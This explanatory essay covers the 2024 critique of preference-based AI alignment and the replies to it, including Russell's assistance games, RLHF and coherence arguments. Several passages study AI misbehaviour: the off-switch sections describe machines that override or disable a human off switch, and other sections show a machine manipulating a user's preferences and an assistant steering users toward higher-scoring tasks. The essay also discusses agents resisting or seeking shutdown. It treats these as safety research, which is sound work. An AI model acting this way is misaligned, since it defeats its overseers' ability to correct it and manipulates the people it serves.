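# "Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment": the critique of preference-based alignment and the replies to it

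## The preference-based approach and the case for it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with the values of one or more people. Values are hard to specify, so many researchers work with people's preferences, which are easier to define. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue that satisfying preferences is the wrong target. They propose that each AI system should meet standards suited to its social role and agreed on by the people it affects. They still consider preferences useful evidence of what people value, and for narrow tasks they accept training a system on a learned measure of what people like.

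Their name for the view they attack is preferentism, a term they borrow from the philosophy of welfare. They break it into four theses:

1. People behave roughly as if they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, and a utility or reward function can represent those preferences.
2. A rational agent maximizes expected utility, and engineers should design and analyze AI systems by that standard.
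3. An AI system is aligned with one person when it acts so as to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system is aligned with many people when it does the same for their aggregate preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the preference-based approach as a cluster of views, and they say that most approaches to alignment assume two or more of them. Someone can hold some of these views without holding them all, for example by thinking that people often act against their own preferences but still wanting machines to satisfy those preferences.

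### Preferences, utility and reward

A preference is a ranking of one option over another. Preferring tea to coffee can mean tending to choose tea, liking it more, or judging it better overall. The mathematics is the same in all three cases.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. If all outcomes are certain, only the order of the numbers matters. When outcomes are uncertain, the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers matter too. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, and is indifferent between coffee for sure and a gamble with a 70% chance of tea and a 30% chance of water. If water has a utility of 0 and tea has a utility of 1, then coffee has a utility of 0.7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a person's preferences among gambles obey a few axioms, some utility function represents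 that person as always choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Expected utility theory is the view that rational agents choose this way, though philosophers dispute whether rationality requires obeying the axioms.

A reward function gives a number to each step of behavior, and the system maximizes the total over time. A delivery robot might get −1 for every minute on the road and +50 for handing over the parcel, so a ten-minute delivery totals 40.

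Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its reward function from people's comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, in three steps. First, labelers wrote example answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate them. Next, labelers compared models' answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that gives any prompt and answer a single score. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusted the language model to raise the scores. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It also generates no new answers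 during fine-tuning, which saves work that PPO requires (*Large Language Models*, 2026).

The first thesis enters RLHF through the formula used to fit the reward model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the formula puts the probability that a labeler prefers A at 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). If A scores one point higher than B, this probability is 73%, and if A scores two points higher, it is 88%. This is the two-option case of Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β is a constant. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected utility. The formula therefore assumes that a labeler has a definite score for every answer and chooses by those scores with some noise, though an engineer can run RLHF without believing this about people.

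### Russell's reasons

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the most developed case for building machines around preferences in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He restates the book's three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

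Russell's main argument for the preference-based approach is that fixed objectives are dangerous. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people write down an objective and the machine optimizes it. This works in chess, but in the wider world people are very unlikely to write the objective completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a wrong objective has reason to acquire resources and block anyone who tries to interfere. His everyday example is the social media algorithm that maximizes clicks, which it can do by changing users so that their clicks are more predictable. If the machine's task is instead to pursue people's own objectives, whatever these turn out to be, nobody has to write them down in advance.

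Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines preferences broadly, as preferences among "lotteries over complete futures", meaning gambles on entire ways the world could go. The evidence for these preferences includes requests, commands and inaction, and even the artifacts and social structures people have made. An objection to inferring people's deepest wishes from their clicks therefore does not apply to his view. He also lists problems he has not solved. A machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the loser of a chess game wanted to lose. Preferences also change over time, so it is unclear whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the person of 2035.

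Russell denies that he wants to install anyone's ethics in machines. Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, had objected in an essay that people don't universally agree on values for AI to align with. Gardels then published Russell's answer, much of it quoted from the 2019 book, in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell was answering Gardels, not the 2024 paper. He considers "putting in values" the mistake to avoid, because getting them right is so hard and getting them wrong could be catastrophic. He would have machines learn to predict, separately for each of billions of people, which life that person would prefer, while treating the predictions as highly uncertain. Moral dilemmas worry him less. He says that there are good arguments on both sides of a dilemma, and that a machine could solve most of them the wrong way without catastrophe for humanity. This last step seems too quick, because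 an assistant with a billion users would resolve many dilemmas in the same direction, which could do a lot of harm without being catastrophic.

### Assistance games and the off switch

The formal version of Russell's proposal is the assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and share one reward function, but at first only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it as the person acts. Its success depends on the true reward, not the person's approval, so in theory it gains nothing by deceiving the person and can benefit from asking questions.

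In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used this setting to ask when a machine would let a person switch it off. The machine can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off. Suppose that, given the machine's information, the plan is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

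- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a person who always judges rightly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting beats acting by 4, the expected harm that the person's veto prevents. This result doesn't require a rule of obedience, because the person has information the machine lacks and the switch conveys it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that waiting is strictly the best option if the person is rational and the machine assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

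But people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong call with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e, or 6 − 10e, which is better than acting immediately only while e is below 0.4. The threshold is this high because the machine is only 60% confident that the plan is good. More generally, let p be that confidence, with p at least one half. Waiting is then worth 10(p − e) and acting is worth 20p − 10, so waiting is better only while e is below 1 − p, and a machine that is 95% confident will override a person who errs one time in ten.

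A machine should not always let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which ought not to offer the toddler an off switch. They also warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct, and that making a machine artificially unsure will make it less useful. In their model, the switch is the only source of information about what the person wants. If there were another source, the machine might do better to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide. The safety argument therefore depends on the machine having the right amount of doubt, and a machine can become confident in the wrong answer if the possibilities it considers don't include what the person really wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues grant that uncertainty about the utility function may be one way to avoid bad incentives, but they doubt that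 a utility function is the right thing to be uncertain about.

### AssistanceZero

For a long time researchers could solve only toy assistance games, with fewer than twenty possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved one with more than 10^400 possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the person can see the blueprint. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns +1, and each incorrect one earns −1.

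PPO, the algorithm used in RLHF, did badly. A simulated person needed 203 block actions with the basic PPO assistant and 200 with no assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to a noisy reward signal. Early in training, the assistant cannot predict the goal and places most blocks wrongly, so PPO learns to build little or nothing. Their method separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the blueprint and the person's next move, and a tree search like the one in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, uses those predictions to plan. With this assistant, the simulated person needed 158 actions, and the assistant built 27% of the house.

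They then used a more realistic simulated person to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One worked like code autocomplete, and the other was further fine-tuned on the moves of a human expert helper, as in the first stage of RLHF. The simulated person took 245 actions alone, 240 and 241 with the two imitators, and 179 with AssistanceZero. Sixteen real people also tried the assistants and rated their helpfulness on a five-point scale. They gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the fine-tuned imitator 1.7, and a human expert 4.0. (The expert was Micah Carroll, who co-wrote the critique of preferentism.) Participants were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero broke the rest.

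This is good evidence that assistance games are computationally feasible well beyond toy cases. It is weaker evidence that they beat RLHF, because they weren't compared with a full RLHF baseline. RLHF for language models compares single responses, but single actions here, such as a step left and a step up, are hard to rank. A blueprint is also an unusually well-defined goal and involves no conflict of values.

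One detail of the experiment counts against the first thesis of preferentism. The team trained the assistant with simulated people, and those built purely to maximize reward predicted real players poorly. These reward maximizers finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The simulations that produced the best assistants combined planning with imitation of real players' actions.

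### From one person to many

With many people, the preferentist needs a way of combining preferences, and the usual argument for a weighted sum is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set it out, the premises are that each person's preferences obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that the AI system's preferences obey them too, that everyone shares the same beliefs about probabilities, and that whenever all the people prefer one option to another, so does the AI system. It follows that the system's utility function must have the form

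U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

where U₁ to Uₙ are the individual utility functions and the weights w₁ to wₙ are the same for every outcome.

To see why other rules fail, take a system that scores each outcome by how the worst-off person does. Ann and Ben can have a sure outcome worth 4 to each of them, or a coin flip that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. Both prefer the flip, which is worth 5 to each in expectation. The system scores the sure outcome at 4 and the flip at 0, since someone always ends up with nothing, so it picks the sure outcome against both their preferences. A weighted sum never goes against a preference that everyone shares. The theorem appeals to designers of AI systems because it seems to derive utilitarian arithmetic from coherence and a very modest requirement to respect unanimity.

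The theorem does not fix the weights, and even giving one person all the weight satisfies its premises. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights by imagining a risk-neutral chooser who does not know which person they will be and treats every position as equally likely. Equal weights also mean little unless different people's utilities are on a common scale.

In his answer to Gardels, Russell defends summing preferences as a way of respecting plurality. He argues that if an action affects only one society, the sum reflects only that society's values, and if it affects two with conflicting preferences, tradeoffs are unavoidable whoever makes the choice. RLHF as developers practice it also aggregates preferences, though more crudely, by pooling the comparisons of many labelers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that this amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option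 by its place in every voter's ranking.

### How dominant is it?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe preferentism as the dominant practice of AI alignment. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) provide some numbers on this in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started with four highly cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, sorted these by citation count, and dropped the ones that mention value alignment only in passing, which left 94. Two annotators read each paper and answered thirteen questions about how it treats values.

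Of the papers, 82% used preferences to represent values, while 9% based values on principles. 87% included utility maximization in their technical framework, explicitly or implicitly, and 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values.

The sampling largely explains the first two figures. Three of the four seed papers are landmark RLHF papers, including the one by Ouyang and colleagues, and the fourth also studies training on preferences. Papers that cite them will mostly be about learning from preferences, and RLHF maximizes a reward by construction, so the 87% is unsurprising, as Smart and colleagues themselves say. They also name the 2024 critique as one of their starting points, so the review is not a fully independent check on it.

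The annotation is less reliable than the reported agreement suggests. Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85%, but their figures for individual questions average about 70%. On the two questions that matter most here, preferences versus principles and utility maximization, agreement was 86% and 84%. But annotators will often agree by chance when most papers get the same answer. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.47 and 0.37.

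The large gap between 82% and 9% would probably remain with better annotation. It is evidence that preference data and reward maximization were the default tools in the literature that grew out of RLHF, up to 2024. It is much weaker evidence that the researchers believed the four theses. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, rather than with any broader notion of human values.

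## Do preferences capture what people value?

A developer can use preference data without believing that preferences are all that people value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the data will still mislead the developer, because people's choices don't accurately reflect their preferences, and their preferences leave out much of what they value.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

Researchers who infer preferences from choices usually rely on Boltzmann rationality, the model behind the RLHF formula. In symbols, the probability of a choice c with expected utility E[U(c)] is

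P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

The model allows only for random mistakes. With two options and any β above 0, it gives the better option a probability of more than half. So if a person makes the same mistake more than half of the time, the model treats the mistake as a preference. Suppose someone is trying to eat less sugar but passes a bakery every day and buys a doughnut nine days out of ten. The best fit gives buying the doughnut a higher utility than walking past, by about 2.2/β (2.2 is the natural logarithm of 9). Another year of the same behavior would only make this estimate more certain.

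Psychologists have found that people make many systematic errors, such as misjudging very high and very low probabilities. Engineers can model the biases they know about, but they will miss the others. They could also try to learn biases and preferences together from behavior, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this cannot work without further assumptions.

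They describe a person as a pair: a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions with whatever biases the person has. A machine sees only the actions. Even if it has seen enough to predict every action perfectly, any reward function fits the behavior when combined with a suitable planner. The doughnut buyer could be:

- someone who wants to do exactly what they do, and is perfectly rational;
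- someone who wants nothing, and whose planner produces these actions regardless;
- someone who hates everything they do, and always picks the worst option by their own standards.

Preferring the simplest explanation probably wouldn't identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the pair. Every pair that fits must contain enough information to generate the behavior, and these three contain almost nothing else, so they are among the simplest. The true pair is probably more complex, because it would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for things, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing the sign of both the reward function and the planner in the true pair also gives the same behavior and makes the program hardly any longer. A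 machine that inferred the reversed pair would work to give people the opposite of what they want.

The argument about reversed signs is a proof, given a reasonable programming language, but the claim that the true explanation is complex is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. Either way, the machine needs some assumptions about human thinking that observation can't provide. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They infer that people share some of them, because people often agree about what others want and when others are mistaken.

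Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest one such assumption, resource rationality, which holds that people make rational use of limited time and thinking power. Habits, for instance, save people the time and effort of planning. A machine that assumed this would give more weight to choices people made after long thought than to hurried ones. It would also rule out the possibility that someone is expertly pursuing what they hate.

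Armstrong and Mindermann objected to this remedy seven years earlier. They considered it extremely difficult in practice and thought it required human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's. The objection about evolution doesn't apply to the 2024 version, which assumes that people pursue their own goals. The practical objection still applies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite systems that infer goals from failed plans, but inferring what someone values in life is much harder.

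The objection refutes the idea that choices alone reveal preferences, but it is not a reason to give up on preferences, since a machine that tried to infer values from behavior would have the same problem. Russell already accepts that machines must take account of how people actually think. The remedy, resource rationality, is also close to his own work. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give "bounded optimality", from a 1994 paper by Russell and Subramanian, as another name for it.

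### Promises and hard choices

A machine that has learned someone's preferences still needs a way to represent them. A standard reward function scores each step by the current state and action alone, so it works only if the state includes everything from the past that matters. Suppose Dana wants to help a friend move house on Saturday if she has promised to, and otherwise wants to stay at home. If the state on Saturday doesn't record the promise, each option gets the same score whether or not she promised, so the function can't rank helping higher only when she did. Recording the promise solves the problem, but an engineer would have to think of every such fact in advance.

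A utility function over whole histories avoids this difficulty. Russell defines preferences over complete futures, so the objection applies to the usual reward functions but not to his view.

A utility function gives each option a single number, so for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think some choices don't fit this. Their example is a person who can stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may have no preference, because freedom and security are incommensurable, meaning they can't be measured on a common scale. The options are not equally good either. If they were, any small bonus would settle the choice, but an extra $100 for emigrating probably wouldn't.

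Some experimental evidence suggests that people's preferences are incomplete in this way. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief from the Technical University of Munich, Li (2026) describes a 2019 study by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half of the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference don't allow. This is stronger evidence against those models than for incommensurable values, because people may also choose inconsistently when they are unsure or careless.

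A preferentist could allow gaps in a person's preferences. One method scores each option with a range instead of a single number. If staying gets 3 to 8 and emigrating gets 4 to 7, the ranges overlap, so neither option is preferred, but an option with 9 to 10 beats both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend methods like this themselves. The preferentist would have to give up the single utility function but could keep preferences as the target of alignment.

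Zhi-Xuan and colleagues anticipate a move to more general preferences and argue that these would be hard to learn and of little use. Suppose a person buys ten apples and then two oranges. They may like apples more, or their utility function may assign 1 to exactly this sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else. The purchases fit both explanations equally well. A plain list of comparisons between histories would avoid utility functions, but twenty yes-or-no decisions already produce about a million histories and 550 billion pairs. The list would also provide no information about any pair left off it.

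"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" grants that every way of representing preferences involves a tradeoff between expressing more and being easy to learn and use. Reward functions are popular because they are compact, so a preferentist who gives up reward functions needs some other compact account of why people prefer what they do.

### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an account of what people value has to include their reasons. They call preference a thin concept because it means only that one option ranks above another. Thick concepts, such as honesty, health and cruelty, both describe and evaluate. Applying them can take a lot of work. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, an observer has to work out what the person affected was trying to do and whether the action brought them closer to it.

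They propose a model of human decisions with three stages: evaluate, commensurate, decide. In the emigration case it would work like this:

1. **Evaluate.** The person judges the options separately by each value. Staying is better for political freedom, and emigrating is better for material security.
2. **Commensurate.** The person weighs the values against each other where they can. A parent who can't afford medicine for a sick child may put security first, and can explain why. Someone else may be unable to rank the two options, and the model then leaves the ranking blank.
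3. **Decide.** The person acts on the ranking, even if it has gaps. They would still reject a third country with neither freedom nor security, since it is worse than each of the others in one respect and better in none.

If the parent emigrates, a machine that has learned their reasons can predict that they might go back if the child recovered, which it couldn't do from a record of this preference alone. A utility function that takes freedom and security as inputs could yield the same prediction, though it couldn't represent the person who is unable to rank the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't test their model against such alternatives. They also don't claim that people go through all three stages every time, since habits can store the results of earlier decisions.

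A preferentist could reply that a person's overall preferences already include these reasons, though nobody seems to have made this reply to the paper in print. In economics, a preference can mean a ranking that reflects everything the person considers relevant, including moral commitments. The parent's preference for emigrating then already reflects how they weighed freedom against security. This reply seems right for a choice the parent has already settled, but the ranking doesn't help predict new choices because it contains only the result of the weighing. The preferentist can still let the machine learn people's reasons in order to predict their preferences, and keep satisfying those preferences as the goal.

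The disagreement is harder to resolve when people have formed their preferences badly. A ranking alone doesn't show whether it came from careful thought or from an addiction. Li describes a concern of Edelman and colleagues (2025) that AI systems aligned with thin values may adopt norms that come from manipulation, addiction and imbalances of power.

### When preferences change

One way to deal with badly formed preferences is to serve the preferences a person would have if they knew more or had thought for longer. This works well for ordinary learning. If someone with a peanut allergy orders a dish without knowing that it contains peanuts, the waiter should not bring it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution, but argue that they don't handle genuine changes of value. A person who adopts a new way of life may come to care about different things without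 having corrected any mistake, so more information won't show which preferences to serve.

The problem is worse if the machine itself causes the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote, Russell and colleagues, 2024) studies a model in which a machine's actions can alter a person's reward function. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the machine shows him one, he rates it at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further one at +100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, a machine that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three.

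The machine could go by Bob's initial preferences instead. This protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he starts out as a believer, the machine will keep him believing, and will win him back if he ever changes his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. If the machine goes by his initial preferences, it should push him into poetry and keep him there.

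Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find problems with all of them. If only the person's final preferences count, the machine is free to manipulate them. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this rule, because people judge an answer after reading it, so the model can get higher ratings by flattering them. Making the machine short-sighted doesn't reliably help either, since clickbait works immediately. The team also devised a more cautious rule, which lets the machine act only if every version of the person that could come about would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, this rule only allows the machine to do nothing.

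Putting Bob's state of mind into the description of the world lets the machine have one reward function again, but someone still has to decide how much each version of Bob counts. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the influence can start to look desirable if the numbers stay the same and only the story changes. For example, the story could be about exercise sessions that a man dreads until they turn him into a keen runner, instead of about conspiracy theories. If the preferences are the same in both cases but only one kind of influence is acceptable, something other than the preferences must make the difference.

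A preferentist could answer that the numbers leave out some preferences, such as Bob's wish not to be deceived. Carroll and colleagues agree that their model cannot directly express preferences about how one's preferences change, and that adding these might help. It would help if Bob's earlier and later selves agreed about what counts as manipulation, but they may well disagree, because people often approve of how they came to hold their beliefs.

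These deliberately simple examples show that each rule can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews plenty of evidence that real preferences shift. For instance, people favor a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. They also tend to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how AI systems shape preferences, so that people would endorse the changes on reflection and are protected from manipulation. But these are standards for judging preferences, and a designer can't simply infer them from the preferences being judged.

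### Russell's answers

Russell raised many of these difficulties himself, two years before the critique appeared. He finds it hard to explain how changing one's preferences could be rational, since the change makes a person's future self less likely to satisfy their present preferences. But babies have to acquire preferences, and he suggests that people do so partly by absorbing the preferences that would explain the behavior of those around them. He warns that machines may gradually mold people to be easier to satisfy, as culture and propaganda already mold them to fit existing power structures. He offers no rule for preventing this, and the later study he co-wrote found serious flaws in every rule it considered.

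Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that alignment researchers, including Russell, often consider only people's preferences about their own lives. But many preferences concern other people, such as a parent's wish for a child to do well, and many depend on social norms. This criticism doesn't fit Russell's definition of preferences, which covers complete futures and so can include what happens to anyone. He also lists the preferences of evil people, and preferences for having more than others, among the unsolved problems of combining preferences.

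Concern for others is also easy to express formally. For example, a parent's utility could be their own welfare plus some fraction of their child's utility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept such formulas as a partial solution, but they still worry that some social influences are oppressive. People with few options may come to want only what is available, and such a formula gives no reason to treat that preference differently from a parent's love.

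Russell answers the charge that he assumes universal values by distinguishing two meanings of "value". In ordinary speech, values are what people use to resolve moral dilemmas. Russell says he means the technical term, which is roughly utility, the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise". The machines he proposes would learn each person's preferences separately, so people wouldn't have to agree on values.

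But in the same exchange with Gardels, Russell adds that if someone's religious belief requires killing you, your right to life wins "every time". A sum of preferences can't guarantee this. If the victim loses a million units of utility by being killed and each believer gains one, a million and one believers outweigh the victim. Russell may have meant this only roughly, since he concludes that it limits how much weight such beliefs can have. But limiting the weight of each person's belief doesn't protect the victim if there are enough believers. A right that holds however many believers there are is a moral standard added to the preferences.

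A richer account of preferences can accommodate much of the critique. It can model human error, rank whole sequences of events rather than just outcomes, leave some options unranked, use reasons to predict preferences, and include people's concern for one another. But preferences alone don't determine whether a person's earlier or later self should count for more, or which influences on their preferences are legitimate. Aligning AI with values instead wouldn't settle these questions by itself, because AI systems can change people's values too.

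## Must a rational agent maximize expected utility?

People's preferences may have gaps, as in the emigration example, but many alignment researchers expected that an advanced AI system's preferences would have none. If so, designers would gain little by building a system with incomplete preferences, because it would fill in the gaps as it became more capable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues disagree, and think that leaving some gaps open could make AI systems safer.

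### The axioms and the money pump

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has four axioms. They concern gambles, and a sure outcome counts as a gamble with one possible result.

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or considers them equally good.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it considers some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B.
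- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% leads to the same result either way, and likewise for any other probability.

An agent that obeys all four axioms of expected utility theory acts as if it were maximizing expected utility. This doesn't show that advanced AI systems will obey the axioms, but many researchers thought they would, because an agent that breaks one seems bound to harm itself by its own standards. The philosopher Elliott Thornley collected statements of this view in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). According to one, if you avoid certain destructive behaviors, "you will be behaving as if you have a utility function".

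The usual argument is the money pump. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a cent for each swap around the circle and end up where they started, three cents poorer. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson examines whether such arguments can support all of expected utility theory. He gives a money-pump argument for completeness and then uses completeness in his arguments for the other three axioms, so those arguments depend on the first.

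Let A be emigrating, A+ emigrating with an extra $100, and B staying. The agent prefers A+ to A but can't compare B with either of them. It starts with A+. A trader offers B for A+, and the agent may accept, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B. The trader then offers A for B, and the agent may accept again. It now has A, although it could have kept A+ by refusing both trades. An agent that considered B exactly as good as A would avoid this loss, because it would refuse to give up A+ for B.

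Thornley answers that the agent can follow a rule of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+, the agent can keep B but must refuse A, which is worse than A+. It therefore ends up with A+ or B, and it does not prefer A+ to B.

Gustafsson replied to Thornley that the agent has no reason to refuse A at that point. Its only options are now A and B, A is not worse than B, and what it could have had earlier should not matter. This last principle is called decision-tree separability, and Gustafsson defends it in his book. Thornley answers that it may well be a principle of rationality, but an agent that breaks it by remembering what it gave up loses nothing, so AI systems are under no pressure to obey it. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he argues only about whether advanced AI systems will satisfy such axioms, not whether rationality requires them.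 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further, taking his answer as a reason to doubt decision-tree separability itself and concluding that rational agents can have incomplete preferences.

Considering only past options is not always enough. If the agent starts with A and can swap it for B, and then B for A+, it misses A+ by keeping A. Sami Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, handles both cases by comparing whole plans. The agent discards any plan whose result it likes less than that of another available plan, picks one of the rest, and never switches to a plan that was worse from its earlier point of view. In the first case it discards the plan that ends with A, and in the second it discards the plan of keeping A. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives the formal results. Thornley thinks his own rule also handles the second case, as long as the agent foresees the later trade.

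### Intractable and uninformative

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even if the money pump argument worked, exact maximization would often be too hard to compute. Suppose an agent has to decide which of 50 projects to fund, and the value of each depends on which others go ahead. The agent has about 10^15 combinations to choose from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara that agents with some simple kinds of utility function can efficiently compute choices that obey the axioms, while agents with many other kinds cannot. Those other agents must either approximate, which breaks the axioms, or obey the axioms and do badly by their original goals.

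This rules out perfect maximizers but not dangerous ones. Chess programs can't compute perfect play either, and they beat every human.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that we can predict very little about what an agent will do from knowing that it is coherent. Even an agent that does nothing maximizes some utility function, such as one that values only doing nothing. Some theorems show that many utility maximizers will seek power or avoid shutdown, but they need extra assumptions about the agent's utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite these theorems as a safety reason for not building maximizers, so they too have to assume that real systems would care about the kinds of outcomes the theorems cover. They would rather predict how AI systems will behave by studying training methods, economic and evolutionary pressures, and the limits of computation.

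Expected utility theory also doesn't specify what an agent should want. For example, it can't determine when a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest supplementing it with formal systems for reasoning about duties and arguments. One kind takes a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which, then computes the combinations that someone could consistently accept. Developers could use such systems to generate training data for language models or to check the models' reasoning.

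### Preferences that stop at the edge of a task

In 2024 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote that most existing AI systems were best thought of as tools. A tool performs a limited computation and stops, and it doesn't try to influence when it stops because it has no representation of its own place in the world. This remark predates today's agents, which work across many tasks and through their users' accounts. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues anticipated such general-purpose assistants and asked how to keep their aims as limited as a tool's.

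One tempting answer is to give the assistant a different reward function for each context, such as each instruction from the user. If s_t is the state at step t and c_t is the context, the assistant maximizes

U = Σ R(s_t, c_t)

An assistant that maximizes its total score across contexts can gain by steering the user toward the instructions that score highest. Suppose it can score at most 9 points per session for sorting email and at most 4 for working on a tax return. Over ten sessions, the user wants five of each, which is worth at most 5 × 9 + 5 × 4 = 65 points. If the assistant instead spends the first tax session persuading the user to hire an accountant, scoring nothing, and then sorts email in the other nine, it can score 9 × 9 = 81.

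The designer could try to balance the rewards. With ten sessions, persuasion stops being worthwhile once a tax session is worth more than 7.2 points. With a hundred sessions, half of each kind, the threshold rises to 8.82, because the one lost session matters less. The designer has to balance the rewards more exactly the longer the assistant runs.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to make the assistant's preferences complete only among possible histories that have the same contexts at the same times. The assistant can rank any two such histories, so it still prefers a correct tax return to a sloppy one. But it has no preference between histories whose contexts or timing differ, such as the one worth 65 and the one worth 81. They adapted the idea from Thornley's work on shutdown, and they regard shutdown as a switch to a context that never gives any reward.

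"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" doesn't claim that giving AI systems incomplete preferences is the only safe design. Assistance games or careful balancing might also work, and if developers built only bounded tools, nobody would need to engineer incomplete preferences. The paper also says it is still unclear how to engineer them at scale.

### Gillen's objection

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, replied to this part of the paper in September 2024, in a public exchange with Zhi-Xuan. He argued that an agent following Thornley's rule would complete its own preferences if it could, and that to do so it only needs some way to change the probabilities of its future decisions. He pointed to the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), in which John Wentworth and David Lorell picture an agent with incomplete preferences as a market of subagents, each with its own utility function.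 The subagents can make contracts with one another that fill in the missing preferences.

Zhi-Xuan answered that subagents can't always trade, and that an agent doesn't have to assign probabilities to its own decisions. It can plan at the outset to end up with A+ or B. Zhi-Xuan also pointed out that the claim about rationality is the paper's own, since Thornley is concerned with what advanced AI agents will do. Gillen replied that an agent's future actions are events like any others, so it should be able to predict them, though he allowed that his argument might fail for agents with a certain kind of imprecise belief.

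They also disagreed about Petersen's rule. Gillen said that an agent following it acts like one with complete preferences, because it picks an acceptable plan arbitrarily and then sticks to it. Gillen added that designers who are happy with any of these plans could make the choice themselves and build an ordinary maximizer. Zhi-Xuan granted that the agent might look like a maximizer once it had committed to a plan, but still expected incomplete preferences to prevent some attempts to avoid or seek shutdown.

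Gillen then gave the example of an agent that first finds out whether it has had good luck, which has a probability of 90%. It can then shut itself down or carry on. It prefers carrying on after good luck to carrying on after bad luck, and can't compare either with shutdown. By default it shuts itself down half the time. But it could commit in advance to shutting down every time after bad luck and 44.4% of the time after good luck.

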